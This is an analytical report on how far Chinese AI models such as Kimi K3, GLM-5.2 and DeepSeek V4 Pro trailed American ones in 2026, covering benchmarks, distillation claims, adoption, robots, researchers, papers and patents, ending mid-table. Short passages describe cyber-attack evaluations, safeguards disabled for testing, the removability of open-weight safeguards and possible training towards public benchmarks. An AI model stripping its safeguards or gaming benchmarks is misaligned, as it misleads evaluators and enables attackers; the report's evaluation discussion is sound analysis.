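Kimi K3 led some observers to conclude that China had caught up. Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reports that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argued that Kimi K3 had overturned the usual estimate of a six-to-eight-month lag. Kimi K3 ranked third on Artificial Analysis's index, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Fable 5 had come out 37 days before Kimi K3, so the formula gives a lag of about five weeks on that index. Kimi K3 looks much less like a sudden leap on the ECI, where its preliminary score was exactly on the Chinese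 trend line, as the blogger thezvi noted in *On Kimi K3*.

### Abilities that one number hides

Two indexes can give different results for the same model because they combine different tests. Epoch calls the idea of a single capability number over-simplified and also publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity.

A single number for the gap can leave out large differences between skills. In July 2026, China had no lag in frontend code, the part of a website that users see, but a substantial one in advanced mathematics. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 took first place on Arena's frontend code leaderboard, with 1,679 points to Claude Fable 5's 1,631. No Chinese model had led that ranking before. But on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, Kimi K3 scored about 39%, while some American models scored close to 90%.

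The overall gap depends on the mix of tests. Suppose the follower's best model scores 150 in mathematics and 160 in coding, and the leader's scores 162 and 158. If the two subjects count equally, the follower averages 155 and the leader 160, a gap of 5 points. If coding counts for three-quarters, the averages are 157.5 and 159, and the gap falls to 1.5 points. The ECI's method is more complicated than an average, but the choice of benchmarks affects it in a similar way.

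In August 2026 researchers rebuilt the ECI with four abilities instead of one because they wanted to include people as test-takers, and a single scale couldn't fit both people and models. Most people find abstract visual puzzles easy and graduate-level science questions very hard, while many models have the opposite pattern. In the new version, each benchmark has a weight for each ability, and a test-taker's expected score depends on the weighted sum of its abilities minus the benchmark's difficulty. The researchers named the abilities after the benchmarks that depended on them most: fluid intelligence (abstract puzzles), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (long tasks with many steps), and performance on older question-and-answer tests.

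This version predicted held-out scores much better than a one-ability version did, which is good evidence that the benchmarks measure more than one thing. It is weaker evidence that AI models differ in four ways, because some of the improvement probably comes from fitting people and AI models together.

The data are also too thin to give a reliable lag for each ability. The researchers had only about 6% of the possible scores, or roughly six for each test-taker. Repeated runs of their calculation found different sets of abilities until the researchers assumed that experts do at least as well as average people on every ability and that new releases in a model family tend to improve on older ones. Even then, four of the ten runs disagreed with the other six about where some older models and the human groups stood on agentic capabilities. No frontier model had taken the eight tests that best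 define the question-and-answer ability, so a lag on that scale would come almost entirely from the assumptions.

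## Why evaluators report different gaps for the same model

Evaluators disagreed widely about how far three Chinese models released in 2026 were behind the best American models. They put the gap at two or eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a few weeks or six months for Z.ai's GLM-5.2, and anywhere from a few weeks to six months for Moonshot's Kimi K3. The estimates differed mainly because the evaluators chose different tasks, ran the models under different conditions and disagreed about which American models to count, with random error accounting for little of the difference.

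### DeepSeek V4 Pro

The US government tests AI models at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the American frontier. According to DeepSeek's own results, the model was about as capable as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. On CAISI's tests it performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old.

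CAISI used nine benchmarks in five subjects. All the scores are percentages.

| Benchmark | Subject | Public tasks? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | Yes | 97 | 90 | 92 | 100 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | Yes | 96 | 93 | 95 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | Yes | 96 | 92 | 94 | 99 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | Yes | 90 | 87 | 91 | 96 |
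| FrontierScience | Science | Yes | 74 | 74 | 72 | 79 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | Yes | 74 | 73 | 79 | 81 |
| PortBench | Software | No | 44 | 41 | 60 | 78 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cybersecurity | Yes | 32 | 32 | 46 | 71 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | No | 46 | No result | 63 | 79 |

V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests and came within three points of GPT-5.5. It did much worse on the two benchmarks whose tasks developers can't download: PortBench, where a model has to rewrite a program in another programming language, and ARC-AGI-2, which consists of abstract puzzles.

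A model trained on a benchmark's questions, or on close copies of them, can score well without having the skill the benchmark is meant to measure. Held-out benchmarks guard against this problem, called contamination. V4 Pro's scores have simpler explanations than contamination, although they look like a case of it. The mathematics tests are too easy to show a large gap between these models, which all scored at least 90%. V4 Pro also did badly on the cybersecurity benchmark, even though its tasks are public. And GPT-5.4 mini, an American model, fell just as steeply, from 73% on the public software test to 41% on the private one, PortBench. PortBench may simply be better at separating the strongest models from the rest.

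DeepSeek's report didn't include V4 Pro's weakest subjects, which is enough to explain the company's two-month figure, though DeepSeek may still have trained towards public tests.

CAISI combined the scores using a simple form of item response theory, on a scale where 400 points mean a tenfold difference in the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro got 800, Opus 4.6 got 999 and GPT-5.5 got 1,260, each with a margin of error of about 28 points. The odds of solving a given task were therefore about 14 times as high for GPT-5.5 as for V4 Pro, and about three times as high for Opus 4.6 as for V4 Pro.

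### GLM-5.2

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 and placed its coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which was then 19 days old. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a longer gap. Overall, GLM-5.2 performed like OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, a lag of about six months. In cybersecurity it performed like Opus 4.6, from February, a lag of about four months.

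CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding. But the model scored 42% on PortBench, compared with 61% for Opus 4.8, and did no better than V4 Pro had two months earlier.

CAISI changed its tests between the two reports, which put China's overall lag at eight months and then six. GLM-5.2's overall score draws on 15 benchmarks in cybersecurity, software, science and mathematics. It excludes ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 points. Some of the apparent narrowing could come from dropping a subject in which Chinese models did badly.

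CAISI had changed its tests before. Its November 2025 evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking used eight benchmarks, which did not include PortBench or ARC-AGI-2. Item response theory can combine old and new results, but it can't correct for a change in which subjects count.

### Kimi K3

Kimi K3 did very well in its first rankings after its release on 16 July. Artificial Analysis (2026) placed it third with 57 points, compared with 51 for GLM-5.2 and 44 for V4 Pro. It led Arena's front-end coding ranking and tied with GPT-5.6 Sol in the broader text ranking, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026).

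On 23 July 2026, the British and American governments' testing centres, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI, published a much less flattering result in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. They used ExploitBench, a public benchmark of 41 real software flaws that measures how far a model gets towards a working attack, and a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the American average on ExploitBench.

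| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| ExploitBench flaws taken to the most severe level | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached on the simulated network | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest publicly available American models did so in six and seven.

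Measured in months, however, the cybersecurity gap looks fairly ordinary. In its GLM-5.2 report, CAISI measured GPT-5.5 at 41% on ExploitBench. That is higher than Kimi K3's score, and GPT-5.5 came out in late April, nearly three months before Kimi K3. Kimi K3 did beat GLM-5.2, whose cybersecurity skills matched those of an American model from February. Kimi K3 therefore lags by roughly three to five months, close to the 4.4 months on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The gap in points was so large because American models had improved very quickly since the spring.

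This estimate is rough. UK AISI and CAISI could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot's Kimi K3 was hosted, and its overall cybersecurity rating is based on ExploitBench alone. ExploitBench scores also depend on how the test is set up. GLM-5.2 scored 21% when CAISI tested it and 24% in the joint assessment two weeks later, a difference of about three times the first result's stated error.

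### Which tests count

Kimi K3's scores seem to have depended more on the subject of the test than on whether Moonshot could have seen the questions. It did badly on ExploitBench, which is public, but came second to Fable 5 on AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis's private test of long office tasks. It also came first, with 53%, on a test of automating work across business software.

Moonshot published results for Kimi K3 on 35 benchmarks. scaling01 counted 12 for vision, 12 for agents, eight for coding, three for knowledge and reasoning, and none for cybersecurity or demanding mathematics. Kimi K3 did impressively on this selection, beating Opus 4.8 on 30 benchmarks, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12, but the selection leaves out its weakest subjects.

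The Artificial Analysis index also gives some kinds of work more weight than others. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of it, by scaling01's count, and it does not adjust for each test's difficulty. scaling01 regards it as a good measure of everyday usefulness but a poor one of general ability, so a company choosing a model for office work might reasonably prefer it to the Epoch index.

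CAISI, by contrast, gives each subject equal weight in its analysis of V4 Pro, and each benchmark equal weight within its subject. ARC-AGI-2 is the only test of abstract reasoning, so it counts three times as much as any one of the three mathematics tests. A plain average of the percentages in the V4 Pro table, which is simpler than CAISI's method, shows how much the weighting matters:

| Weighting | GPT-5.5's average lead over V4 Pro (percentage points) |
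|---|---|
| Five subjects count equally | 20 |
| Nine benchmarks count equally | 14 |
| Science and mathematics benchmarks only, counted equally | 3 |

The right weighting depends on what the comparison is for. A government worried about cyberattacks should give cybersecurity far more than a fifth of the weight, while a school choosing a mathematics tutor should give it none.

### Budgets, prompts and safeguards

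An evaluator has to decide how much work a model may do on each task. CAISI limits the number of tokens the model can read and write, counting output in full, new input at 23% and total input at 2%. Suppose a model writes 300,000 tokens and reads 500,000 new ones, and its total input comes to 2 million because it rereads its notes at every step. It uses 300,000 + 115,000 + 40,000 = 455,000 weighted tokens, which is under the limit of 500,000 for SWE-Bench Verified.

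Equal token limits make the comparison fair in one sense, but they penalise models that need more tokens. scaling01 thinks Kimi K3 still reasons less efficiently than American models. CAISI says its token limits, its prompts and the software it runs the models in probably explain why its SWE-Bench Verified scores are lower than other evaluators'.

If evaluators capped spending instead of tokens, some Chinese models would do better. Artificial Analysis found that V4 Pro cost about $0.04 per task on its index and Opus 4.8 about $1.80, so a customer could run V4 Pro about 45 times for the price of one Opus run. The extra runs help only when it is easy to tell which answer is right. Kimi K3 wouldn't gain much, since its $0.94 per task was close to GPT-5.6 Sol's $1.04.

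Scores also depend on the prompt. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics with a prompt that Z.ai recommends, and the model scored 5–10% lower without it. That difference is enough to change the ranking on tests where the best models are only a few points apart.

Safeguards are the filters and training that make a model refuse dangerous requests. For the cybersecurity tests, UK AISI and CAISI used versions of the American models with the outer layer of filters switched off, because refusals would have hidden what the models could do. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the tasks, and anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove its safeguards. The reported gap therefore describes what the models can do. An attacker who has only the public versions, which keep the filters, faces a smaller gap and might get more help from the Chinese model.

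### Distillation

The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain why Kimi K3 was strong in general but weak in cybersecurity. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for help with attacks, so a collection of Claude's answers would contain plenty of programming and general knowledge but little advanced help with attacks. A model trained on those answers would copy Claude's strengths unevenly. GLM-5.2 doesn't fit this pattern, because CAISI found it closer to the frontier in cybersecurity than overall. Distillation may therefore explain Kimi K3's results, but it doesn't explain the results of Chinese models in general.

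Sources disagree about how much Moonshot relied on distillation. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused the company of copying Fable 5. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* reports that Moonshot denies distilling Kimi K3 from other models. Fable 5 came out 37 days before Kimi K3, and the article quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert saying that it probably came too late to serve as a teacher. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that other researchers also saw no evidence for the accusation.

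Lambert's objection applies only to Fable 5. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) reports that by February 2026 Anthropic had traced more than 3.4 million exchanges with its models to Moonshot, through hundreds of fake accounts. Those answers came from older Claude models, and Moonshot would have had months to use them. Chris McGuire, interviewed for the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, says that Kimi K3 often identifies itself as Claude when users ask. That is weaker evidence, since a model could learn this from Claude's answers posted on the web.

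Distillation probably helped Moonshot build Kimi K3, but the public evidence is too thin to say whether it saved weeks or months. Dean Ball of OpenAI said distillation couldn't explain the model's performance, even though he has a commercial reason to blame copying, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce. Moonshot reports that changes to the model's design and training made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2 at turning compute into capability.

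How much Kimi K3 learned from American models matters more for forecasts than for present measurements, because it solves the same tasks either way. If it learned mostly from American models, Chinese developers would have trouble overtaking the models they copy, and a successful crackdown on copying would widen the gap.

### Models that the public can't use

In its report on V4 Pro, CAISI compared the best publicly released models of each country. Its report on GLM-5.2 also included Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April but hadn't released to the public. Including it raised the best American score on ExploitBench from 41%, scored by GPT-5.5, to 57%.

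Counting an unreleased American model doesn't change the lag if the Chinese model is well below it. scaling01 found that adding Mythos Preview left Kimi K3's lag unchanged. It has more effect on the gap in points and on the time China needs to catch up with the best American model. scaling01 estimated that Mythos Preview would score 161 on the Epoch index, almost the same as Fable 5 at the time. American models reached that level on 7 April if Mythos Preview counts, and on 9 June if it doesn't. Anthropic's staff had been using a version of Mythos Preview since 24 February, which would make the date another six weeks earlier.

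The public gap also depends on when companies and governments allow a release. In June the Trump administration was still debating how Anthropic should release Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Delaying a U.S. release narrows the public gap without making Chinese models any better. scaling01 argued that nobody would have talked about China catching up if OpenAI and Anthropic had already released the next models they were thought to have finished. That may be right, but Chinese companies could also have unreleased models, and outsiders can't test the unreleased models of either country.

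### CAISI's credibility

The US Commerce Department both measures Chinese models, through CAISI, and runs the export controls that restrict Chinese companies. A low score for a Chinese model can make the controls look successful, and a high score can justify tougher ones. Outsiders also cannot check PortBench, one of the tests that most lowered V4 Pro's rating, because CAISI keeps the tasks private.

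CAISI says it fixed its benchmarks before testing V4 Pro, so it couldn't drop those the model did well on. It ran the model on its own servers with DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced DeepSeek's published result on GPQA-Diamond. For GLM-5.2 it reproduced two of Z.ai's results. These checks make it unlikely that CAISI ran the models badly, but they don't establish that PortBench is a fair test. An evaluator that fixes its benchmarks in advance can still favour one side by choosing which subjects they cover.

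CAISI also reports results that favour Chinese developers. V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of the seven benchmarks on which CAISI compared costs, and GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking attempts better than other open-weight models. The strongest reason to trust the eight-month figure is that Epoch AI, which is outside government, found an average lag of seven months from 2023 to 2025 using mostly different benchmarks and a different formula.

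### The July dispute

In the week before Kimi K3 came out, the research company SemiAnalysis wrote that Chinese laboratories were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier", according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*. In June, David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, had put the American lead at six to nine months.

In his 18 July report "China has caught up in frontier AI", Ryan Fedasiuk wrote that the gap had closed to "something approaching a matter of weeks", according to Shen (2026) in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*. The headline of Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* went further, though the article reported that American companies had newer models on the way.

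Lambert estimated in Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* that the gap had shrunk from a debated six to nine months to perhaps three to five. He considered Kimi K3 a true frontier model, built by a company with far fewer resources than its American rivals. scaling01 concluded that China hadn't caught up, and calculated the gap both from the American models just above and below Kimi K3 and from trend lines through each country's best models.

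| Source | What the estimate rests on | Kimi K3's or China's lag |
|---|---|---|
| Fedasiuk | Overall judgement after Kimi K3's release | "A matter of weeks" |
| scaling01 | Artificial Analysis's index, nearest American models | 1.2–1.6 months |
| scaling01 | Artificial Analysis's index, trend lines | 2.9 months |
| Lambert | Overall judgement | 3–5 months |
| scaling01 | Epoch index, nearest American models | 4.4–5.3 months |
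| scaling01 | Epoch index, trend lines | 6.1 months |

The lags estimated from trend lines are longer because fitting a trend discounts Kimi K3 as partly a lucky outlier. If later Chinese models had continued at its level, the shorter estimates would have been more accurate.

Fedasiuk's "weeks" is therefore a fair description of the gap on one index that emphasises coding and agent tasks. It doesn't hold for frontier AI as a whole, given Kimi K3's scores in advanced mathematics and cybersecurity. In an August follow-up on policy, he argued that distillation explained less of China's progress than many in Washington believed, and that ending it would slow Chinese developers but not stop them. He also pointed out that the evidence for distillation came from the companies that complained of it, and asked for CAISI or a similar body to learn to verify such claims independently.

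### August to December

Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, expresses the gap as a percentage. It put Chinese models 9% behind in May 2026 and 6% behind in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to TNW's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported that the gap had fallen to about 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September.

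If these scores are percentages of tasks solved, the gap could have narrowed without Chinese models catching up at all. Suppose the American model fails 30% of tasks and the Chinese one 36%, so they score 70 and 64, a gap of about 9%. If both then cut their failures by 60%, to 12% and 14.4%, they score 88 and 85.6. The gap is now about 3%, although the Chinese model still fails a fifth more often. The other rankings show no such convergence over the summer, when Kimi K3 lost ground on both Artificial Analysis's index and the Epoch index.

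Experts quoted in China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, disagreed about how close China was. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University put the gap at two to three months. Yu Xiaohui, the former president of the state institute that publishes China's compute figures, thought Chinese models were broadly comparable in basic abilities but weaker in demanding reasoning and tool use.

Since July, the gap has narrowed most clearly in cybersecurity. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 14 August, according to NIST. In September an unnamed American AI company reported that Z.ai's newest open-weight model, almost certainly GLM-5.3, was comparable to Mythos Preview at building working attacks. In July GLM-5.2 had scored 21% on ExploitBench to Mythos Preview's 57%, so this was a very large improvement in one release. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee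 on the Chinese Communist Party, cited the company's finding as evidence that Chinese models were no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity.

The committees want tighter rules on Chinese models, which gives them a reason to stress the danger, but their conclusion agrees with CAISI's figures. GLM-5.3 came out four months and a week after the announcement of Mythos Preview, and CAISI had already put GLM-5.2's lag in cybersecurity at about four months. The cybersecurity lag was therefore about the same as in June, but GLM-5.3 was more alarming because its skills matched those of a model that Anthropic had considered too dangerous to release.

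By late November, some forecasts pointed the other way. Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of export controls, problems with Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation. The lag on the Epoch index may already be that long, unless GLM-5.3 or DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, both released since July, has beaten Kimi K3's score.

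## Use, revenue, researchers and publications

Even a model that does well in tests has little effect until people use it, and researchers are needed to build the next one. Governments, companies and academics therefore also count users, downloads, sales, robots, researchers, papers and patents. Ding argues that a country gains more by spreading a technology than by inventing it. If that is right, the counts of use matter most, although they cover China least well.

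### Surveys and user numbers

Survey results on AI use depend heavily on what counts as use. Lynch reports that generative AI reached 53% of the population within three years, but also that the United States ranks 24th in adoption, with 28.3%. The 53% can hardly be a world average, because most people probably live in countries below 28.3%. Only 23 countries have a higher rate than the United States, and Lynch notes that adoption rises strongly with income per person. The two figures must cover different populations or define use differently. For example, one survey might count anyone who has ever tried a chatbot, and another only people who used one last month.

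Business surveys have the same problem. The Next Web reports that 88% of organisations say they use AI, but that figure can include both a bank where three people summarise emails with a chatbot and a bank that has rebuilt its lending around AI. *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S*, from the newsletter China Innovation Watch, reports that China and Europe had the largest increases in 2025 in the use of generative AI across business functions. Those increases don't show that either is ahead, because a country that goes from 40% to 60% still uses AI less than one that goes from 75% to 80%.

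AI companies publish their own counts of weekly users, usually the number of accounts active at least once in seven days. Someone who asks a chatbot for one recipe a week counts as much as a programmer whose AI agents run through every night. When the product is free, the count also doesn't show whether users think it is worth paying for.

### Downloads and tokens

Most Western counts of open-weight model downloads come from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Stanford HAI uses a version of the data that removes repeated requests by the same user on the same day. This version covers only the 200 most-downloaded models each week, which account for about half of all downloads.

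These data count each download toward the country of the model's developer, so they show whose models people choose but not where those people are. Even the developer's country can be unclear. Since 2023, American models have lost share mainly to uploaders with no known affiliation. Some uploaders republish other people's models, for example in a compressed form that fits on a laptop. If a hobbyist republishes an Alibaba model this way, downloads of that copy may not count for China.

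Download counts are also a poor measure of how much a model is used. A student may download a model and never open it, while a company may use a single download to answer millions of customers. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January. The increase started when few people outside the field had heard of DeepSeek, which released R1 that month. It is evidence of fast growth, but it doesn't show how DeepSeek's downloads compared with those of American open-weight models.

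GitHub users can mark projects they like with a star. American AI projects had collected about 30 million stars by 2025 and Chinese ones 9 million, according to Stanford HAI. Like GitHub's project counts, stars leave out developers who use Chinese sites.

Tokens are closer to a measure of work, because a model that does more produces more of them. Marketplaces such as OpenRouter, which offer access to many companies' models through one account, count the tokens each model handles. But these counts leave out customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, and marketplaces attract people who like to switch to whatever is cheapest. Tokens also differ in value. A shop might use a cheap Chinese model to tidy a million product descriptions and an expensive American one to check a single contract. The Chinese model would handle far more tokens, even if the shop cared more about the contract.

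All these counts miss most AI use inside China. People there mainly use Chinese apps from Chinese app stores, and developers can get models from domestic sites such as Alibaba's ModelScope. A Chinese bank that runs a DeepSeek model on its own servers may not appear in any Western count. American companies also run models privately, but Western researchers can at least survey them. Western trackers almost certainly understate how much China uses AI. They are more useful for comparing how well Chinese and American models do in the rest of the world.

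### Industrial robots

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry association, collects statistics on factory robots. Its *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (September 2026) reports that China installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, 59% of the world total, and the United States installed almost 38,500. Many articles still use the 2024 figures, which were 295,000 for China (IFR, *China Tops World Record of 2 Million Factory Robots*, 2025) and 34,200 for the United States (IFR, *U.S. Lags China in Factory Robot Deployment by 5 to 1 Ratio*, 2025). China installed 8.6 times as many robots as the United States in 2024 and 9.2 times as many in 2025.

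| Robots | United States | China | China's multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed in 2024 | 34,200 | 295,000 | 8.6 |
| Installed in 2025 | 38,500 | 354,000 | 9.2 |
| In use, 2024 | 393,700 | 2,027,000 | 5.1 |

China leads in total robots but not in robots per manufacturing worker. In June 2026 IFR put China at 166 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers, behind the United States, which ranked eighth in the world, and far behind South Korea, with 1,220. China has two million robots and roughly 120 million manufacturing workers. The total is a good guide to China's manufacturing power, but the number per worker is a better measure of how far robots have spread through its factories.

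Neither number measures AI. IFR's *117,000 Transport and logistics' robots lead as top application* (2026) defines an industrial robot as an "automatically controlled, reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator programmable in three or more axes", which includes an arm that has repeated the same weld since 1995. The electronics industry installed 96,400 of China's new robots in 2025, carmakers 78,900, and metal and machinery firms 78,700, according to *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) from Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. Carmakers and electronics firms were buying robots long before modern AI, and the figures don't separate robots that use AI from those that don't.

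Even humanoid robots, which seem to need AI more than welding arms do, may be controlled by people. CIW reports that the Chinese company AgiBot has made about 10,000 robots, and that about 100 of its humanoids work up to 17 hours a day under remote control. The robot figures are good evidence that Chinese factories adopt automation quickly, but only weak evidence that they use AI more than American factories do.

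### Revenue

Revenue is harder to inflate than user counts because customers have paid. Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025. By the end of that year, OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue of tens of billions of dollars. Even $20 billion would be about 190 times Z.ai's revenue.

Annualised revenue usually means the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12, whereas the $105 million is what Z.ai earned over a whole year. A company whose monthly revenue climbs steadily from $1 billion in January to $2.1 billion in December earns $18.6 billion that year, but its annualised revenue in December is $25.2 billion, about a third more. This difference is much too small to explain a ratio of 190, but it could change the answer to a forecasting question about two companies of similar size.

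Z.ai is also a poor stand-in for China, because much larger companies sell AI there. According to Rhodium Group, the AI revenue of 13 Chinese companies is less than 8% of their $139 billion in spending, which would be at most about $11 billion this year.

Revenue is use multiplied by price, so a cheap model can earn little even from heavy use. At the prices Artificial Analysis recorded, DeepSeek would have to sell about 45 tasks on V4 Pro to earn what Anthropic earns from one on Opus 4.8.

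Open weights widen the difference between use and revenue. When an American firm runs GLM-5 on rented servers, it pays the cloud company and not Z.ai. Revenue therefore understates how much people use Chinese models, especially where those models are most popular with developers who run them themselves. Revenue is a better guide to which country's companies can pay for their next models out of sales. American companies lead on that measure, although OpenAI and Anthropic also depend heavily on investors.

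### Researchers

Analysts count a country's AI researchers by stock, flow or origin. The stock is the number working in the country at a given time, the flow is the number who arrive or leave during a period, and the origin is the country where they studied. A researcher who earned her first degree in Beijing and moved to California in 2019 to work at Google is part of the American stock, was part of the 2019 flow, and counts as Chinese by origin.

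Stanford HAI takes its figures from Zeki, a data company that identifies people from public records of their research, data and models. Zeki counted 220,520 leading AI authors and inventors in the United States in 2025, compared with 50,460 in India and 48,520 in Germany. Lynch says the United States has the most AI researchers and developers "of any country by far". But Zeki's data exclude China, so they can't show whether the United States has more leading authors and inventors than China does.

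The best-known talent figure comes from Stanford HAI, which reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year. But the flow data it publishes are for net flow (arrivals minus departures), which peaked at 324.6 in 2022 and was 26.0 in 2025. If the 89% comes from the same series, the number of people arriving may not have fallen at all. For example, if 1,000 people arrive in one period and 760 leave, the net gain is 240. If 1,000 arrive in a later period and 974 leave, the net gain is 26, which is 89% lower.

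The numbers of people involved are also small. The data are 12-month averages, apparently of monthly flows, since every country's 2025 value is a whole number of twelfths (India's −16.92, for example, is −203/12). The figure of 26.0 would then mean a net gain of about 312 people in 2025. The 2022 peak would mean about 3,900, less than 2% of the 220,520 people already in the United States. A few hundred exceptional researchers could matter a great deal to a frontier laboratory, but the fall in flow will take many years to change the total much.

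Later data could show that the latest fall was smaller than 80%, because many people update their profiles late. Zeki assumes that people are still in their last known country until their profiles show otherwise, so its figures for the most recent year leave out some arrivals and some departures, which pulls the net flow towards zero. Its data probably also miss many moves between the United States and China, since they don't cover China.

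The Next Web misreports the figure, saying that 80% of the decline since 2017 happened in the last year. If the net flow fell by 80% in the last year to 26, it was about 130 a year earlier. An 89% fall since 2017 implies that it was about 236 then, so the last year would account for about half of the decline.

China looks much stronger in counts of where researchers come from than in counts of where they work. MacroPolo, an American think tank, studied researchers who had papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. Nearly half of the top researchers had taken their first degree in China, but more of that top group worked in the United States than in China. In 2025 Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution studied the careers of the people who wrote DeepSeek's papers, and found that more than half had never left China to study or work. So a Chinese company can build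 a strong laboratory mostly from people trained at home, which makes the flow of researchers to the United States less important, though other Chinese laboratories may not hire in the same way.

### Papers

Among AI papers whose country is known, China's share was 29.2% in both 2023 and 2024, while the American share rose slightly, from 11.6% to 12.0%. China's recorded share of all AI papers fell from 23.2% in 2023 (Stanford HAI, *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*, 2025) to 17.8% in 2024 (2026 edition), but the share with no identifiable country rose from 20.7% to 39.3%, probably because of changes in the database's records. Excluding those papers gives China 29.2% in both years (23.2 divided by 79.3, and 17.8 divided by 60.7). Applying these shares to all papers assumes that the unidentified ones come from the same mix of countries, which nobody can check from these totals.

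The database covers only papers in English, so it misses research that Chinese scientists publish in Chinese. It also captures less and less of the work of the laboratories that build frontier models. Industry produced over 90% of notable models in 2025, but the number of its papers among the year's hundred most cited fell from 17 in 2021 to six in 2024. Companies that keep their methods secret don't get cited for them, and this probably lowers the citation count of the United States more than that of China, where more of the leading laboratories publish their methods.

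Counting citations instead of papers narrows China's lead. Chinese papers received 20.6% of AI citations in 2024 and American ones 12.6%. Among the hundred most-cited papers, the United States is still ahead, by 46 to 41, but it led by 64 to 33 in 2021. Because the list is so short, small changes can look large. Australia went from 2 papers to 14 in a single year, partly because a paper with authors in several countries counts once for each country.

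### Patents

China's share of the world's AI patents is reported as both 69.7% and 74.2%, and each figure is correct for a different year. China received 69.7% of the AI patents granted in 2023, according to Stanford HAI's 2025 edition, and 74.2% of those granted in 2024, according to the 2026 edition. The confusion arises because The Next Web's article about the 2026 report uses the older figure. The article also combines, in one sentence, China's 23.2% share of papers from the 2025 edition with the 20.6% share of citations from the 2026 edition. CIW gives 74.2%, but says that China "holds" that share of the world's AI patents, which makes one year's grants sound like a total built up over decades.

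The Next Web also says that Chinese entities filed these patents. Stanford HAI counts grants, not applications, and credits each invention to the country whose patent office granted it first. China's total therefore includes any American company's invention first granted a patent in Beijing and excludes any Chinese company's invention first granted one in Washington.

How patents are classified as AI makes an even bigger difference. Stanford SCCEI's *China Leads the World in AI Patents* summarises work by Hanming Fang and colleagues, who trained a language model on patents that experts had labelled by hand. They counted 183,302 Chinese and 48,197 American AI patents in 2023. Their Chinese total is about 50% larger than the 122,511 AI patents that Stanford HAI counted worldwide that year. China had nearly four times as many AI patents as the United States by Fang and colleagues' count, and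 about six times as many in Stanford HAI's figures for 2024.

Fang and colleagues compared their classifier with the one the US patent office uses. They measured precision, the share of patents labeled as AI that really are about AI, and recall, the share of real AI patents that the classifier finds. Their classifier had 97% precision and 91% recall, while the official one had 40.5% and 37.5%. Given 1,000 real AI patents, the official classifier would find 375 and wrongly label about 550 others as AI. Its total of about 925 would be close to the true count, even though most of those patents aren't about AI.

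By 2023, AI patents made up about 20% to 21% of all patents in both China and the United States, up from 3% and 15% respectively in 2014. China's fourfold lead in AI patents therefore mostly reflects its roughly fourfold lead in patents overall, rather than a greater focus on AI.

The United States leads in AI patents weighted by citations. A patent gains a forward citation when a later patent refers to it, and researchers often treat these citations as a sign of influence. American patents received 51.9% of forward citations to AI patents granted between 2010 and 2024, and Chinese patents received 29.8%.

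| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
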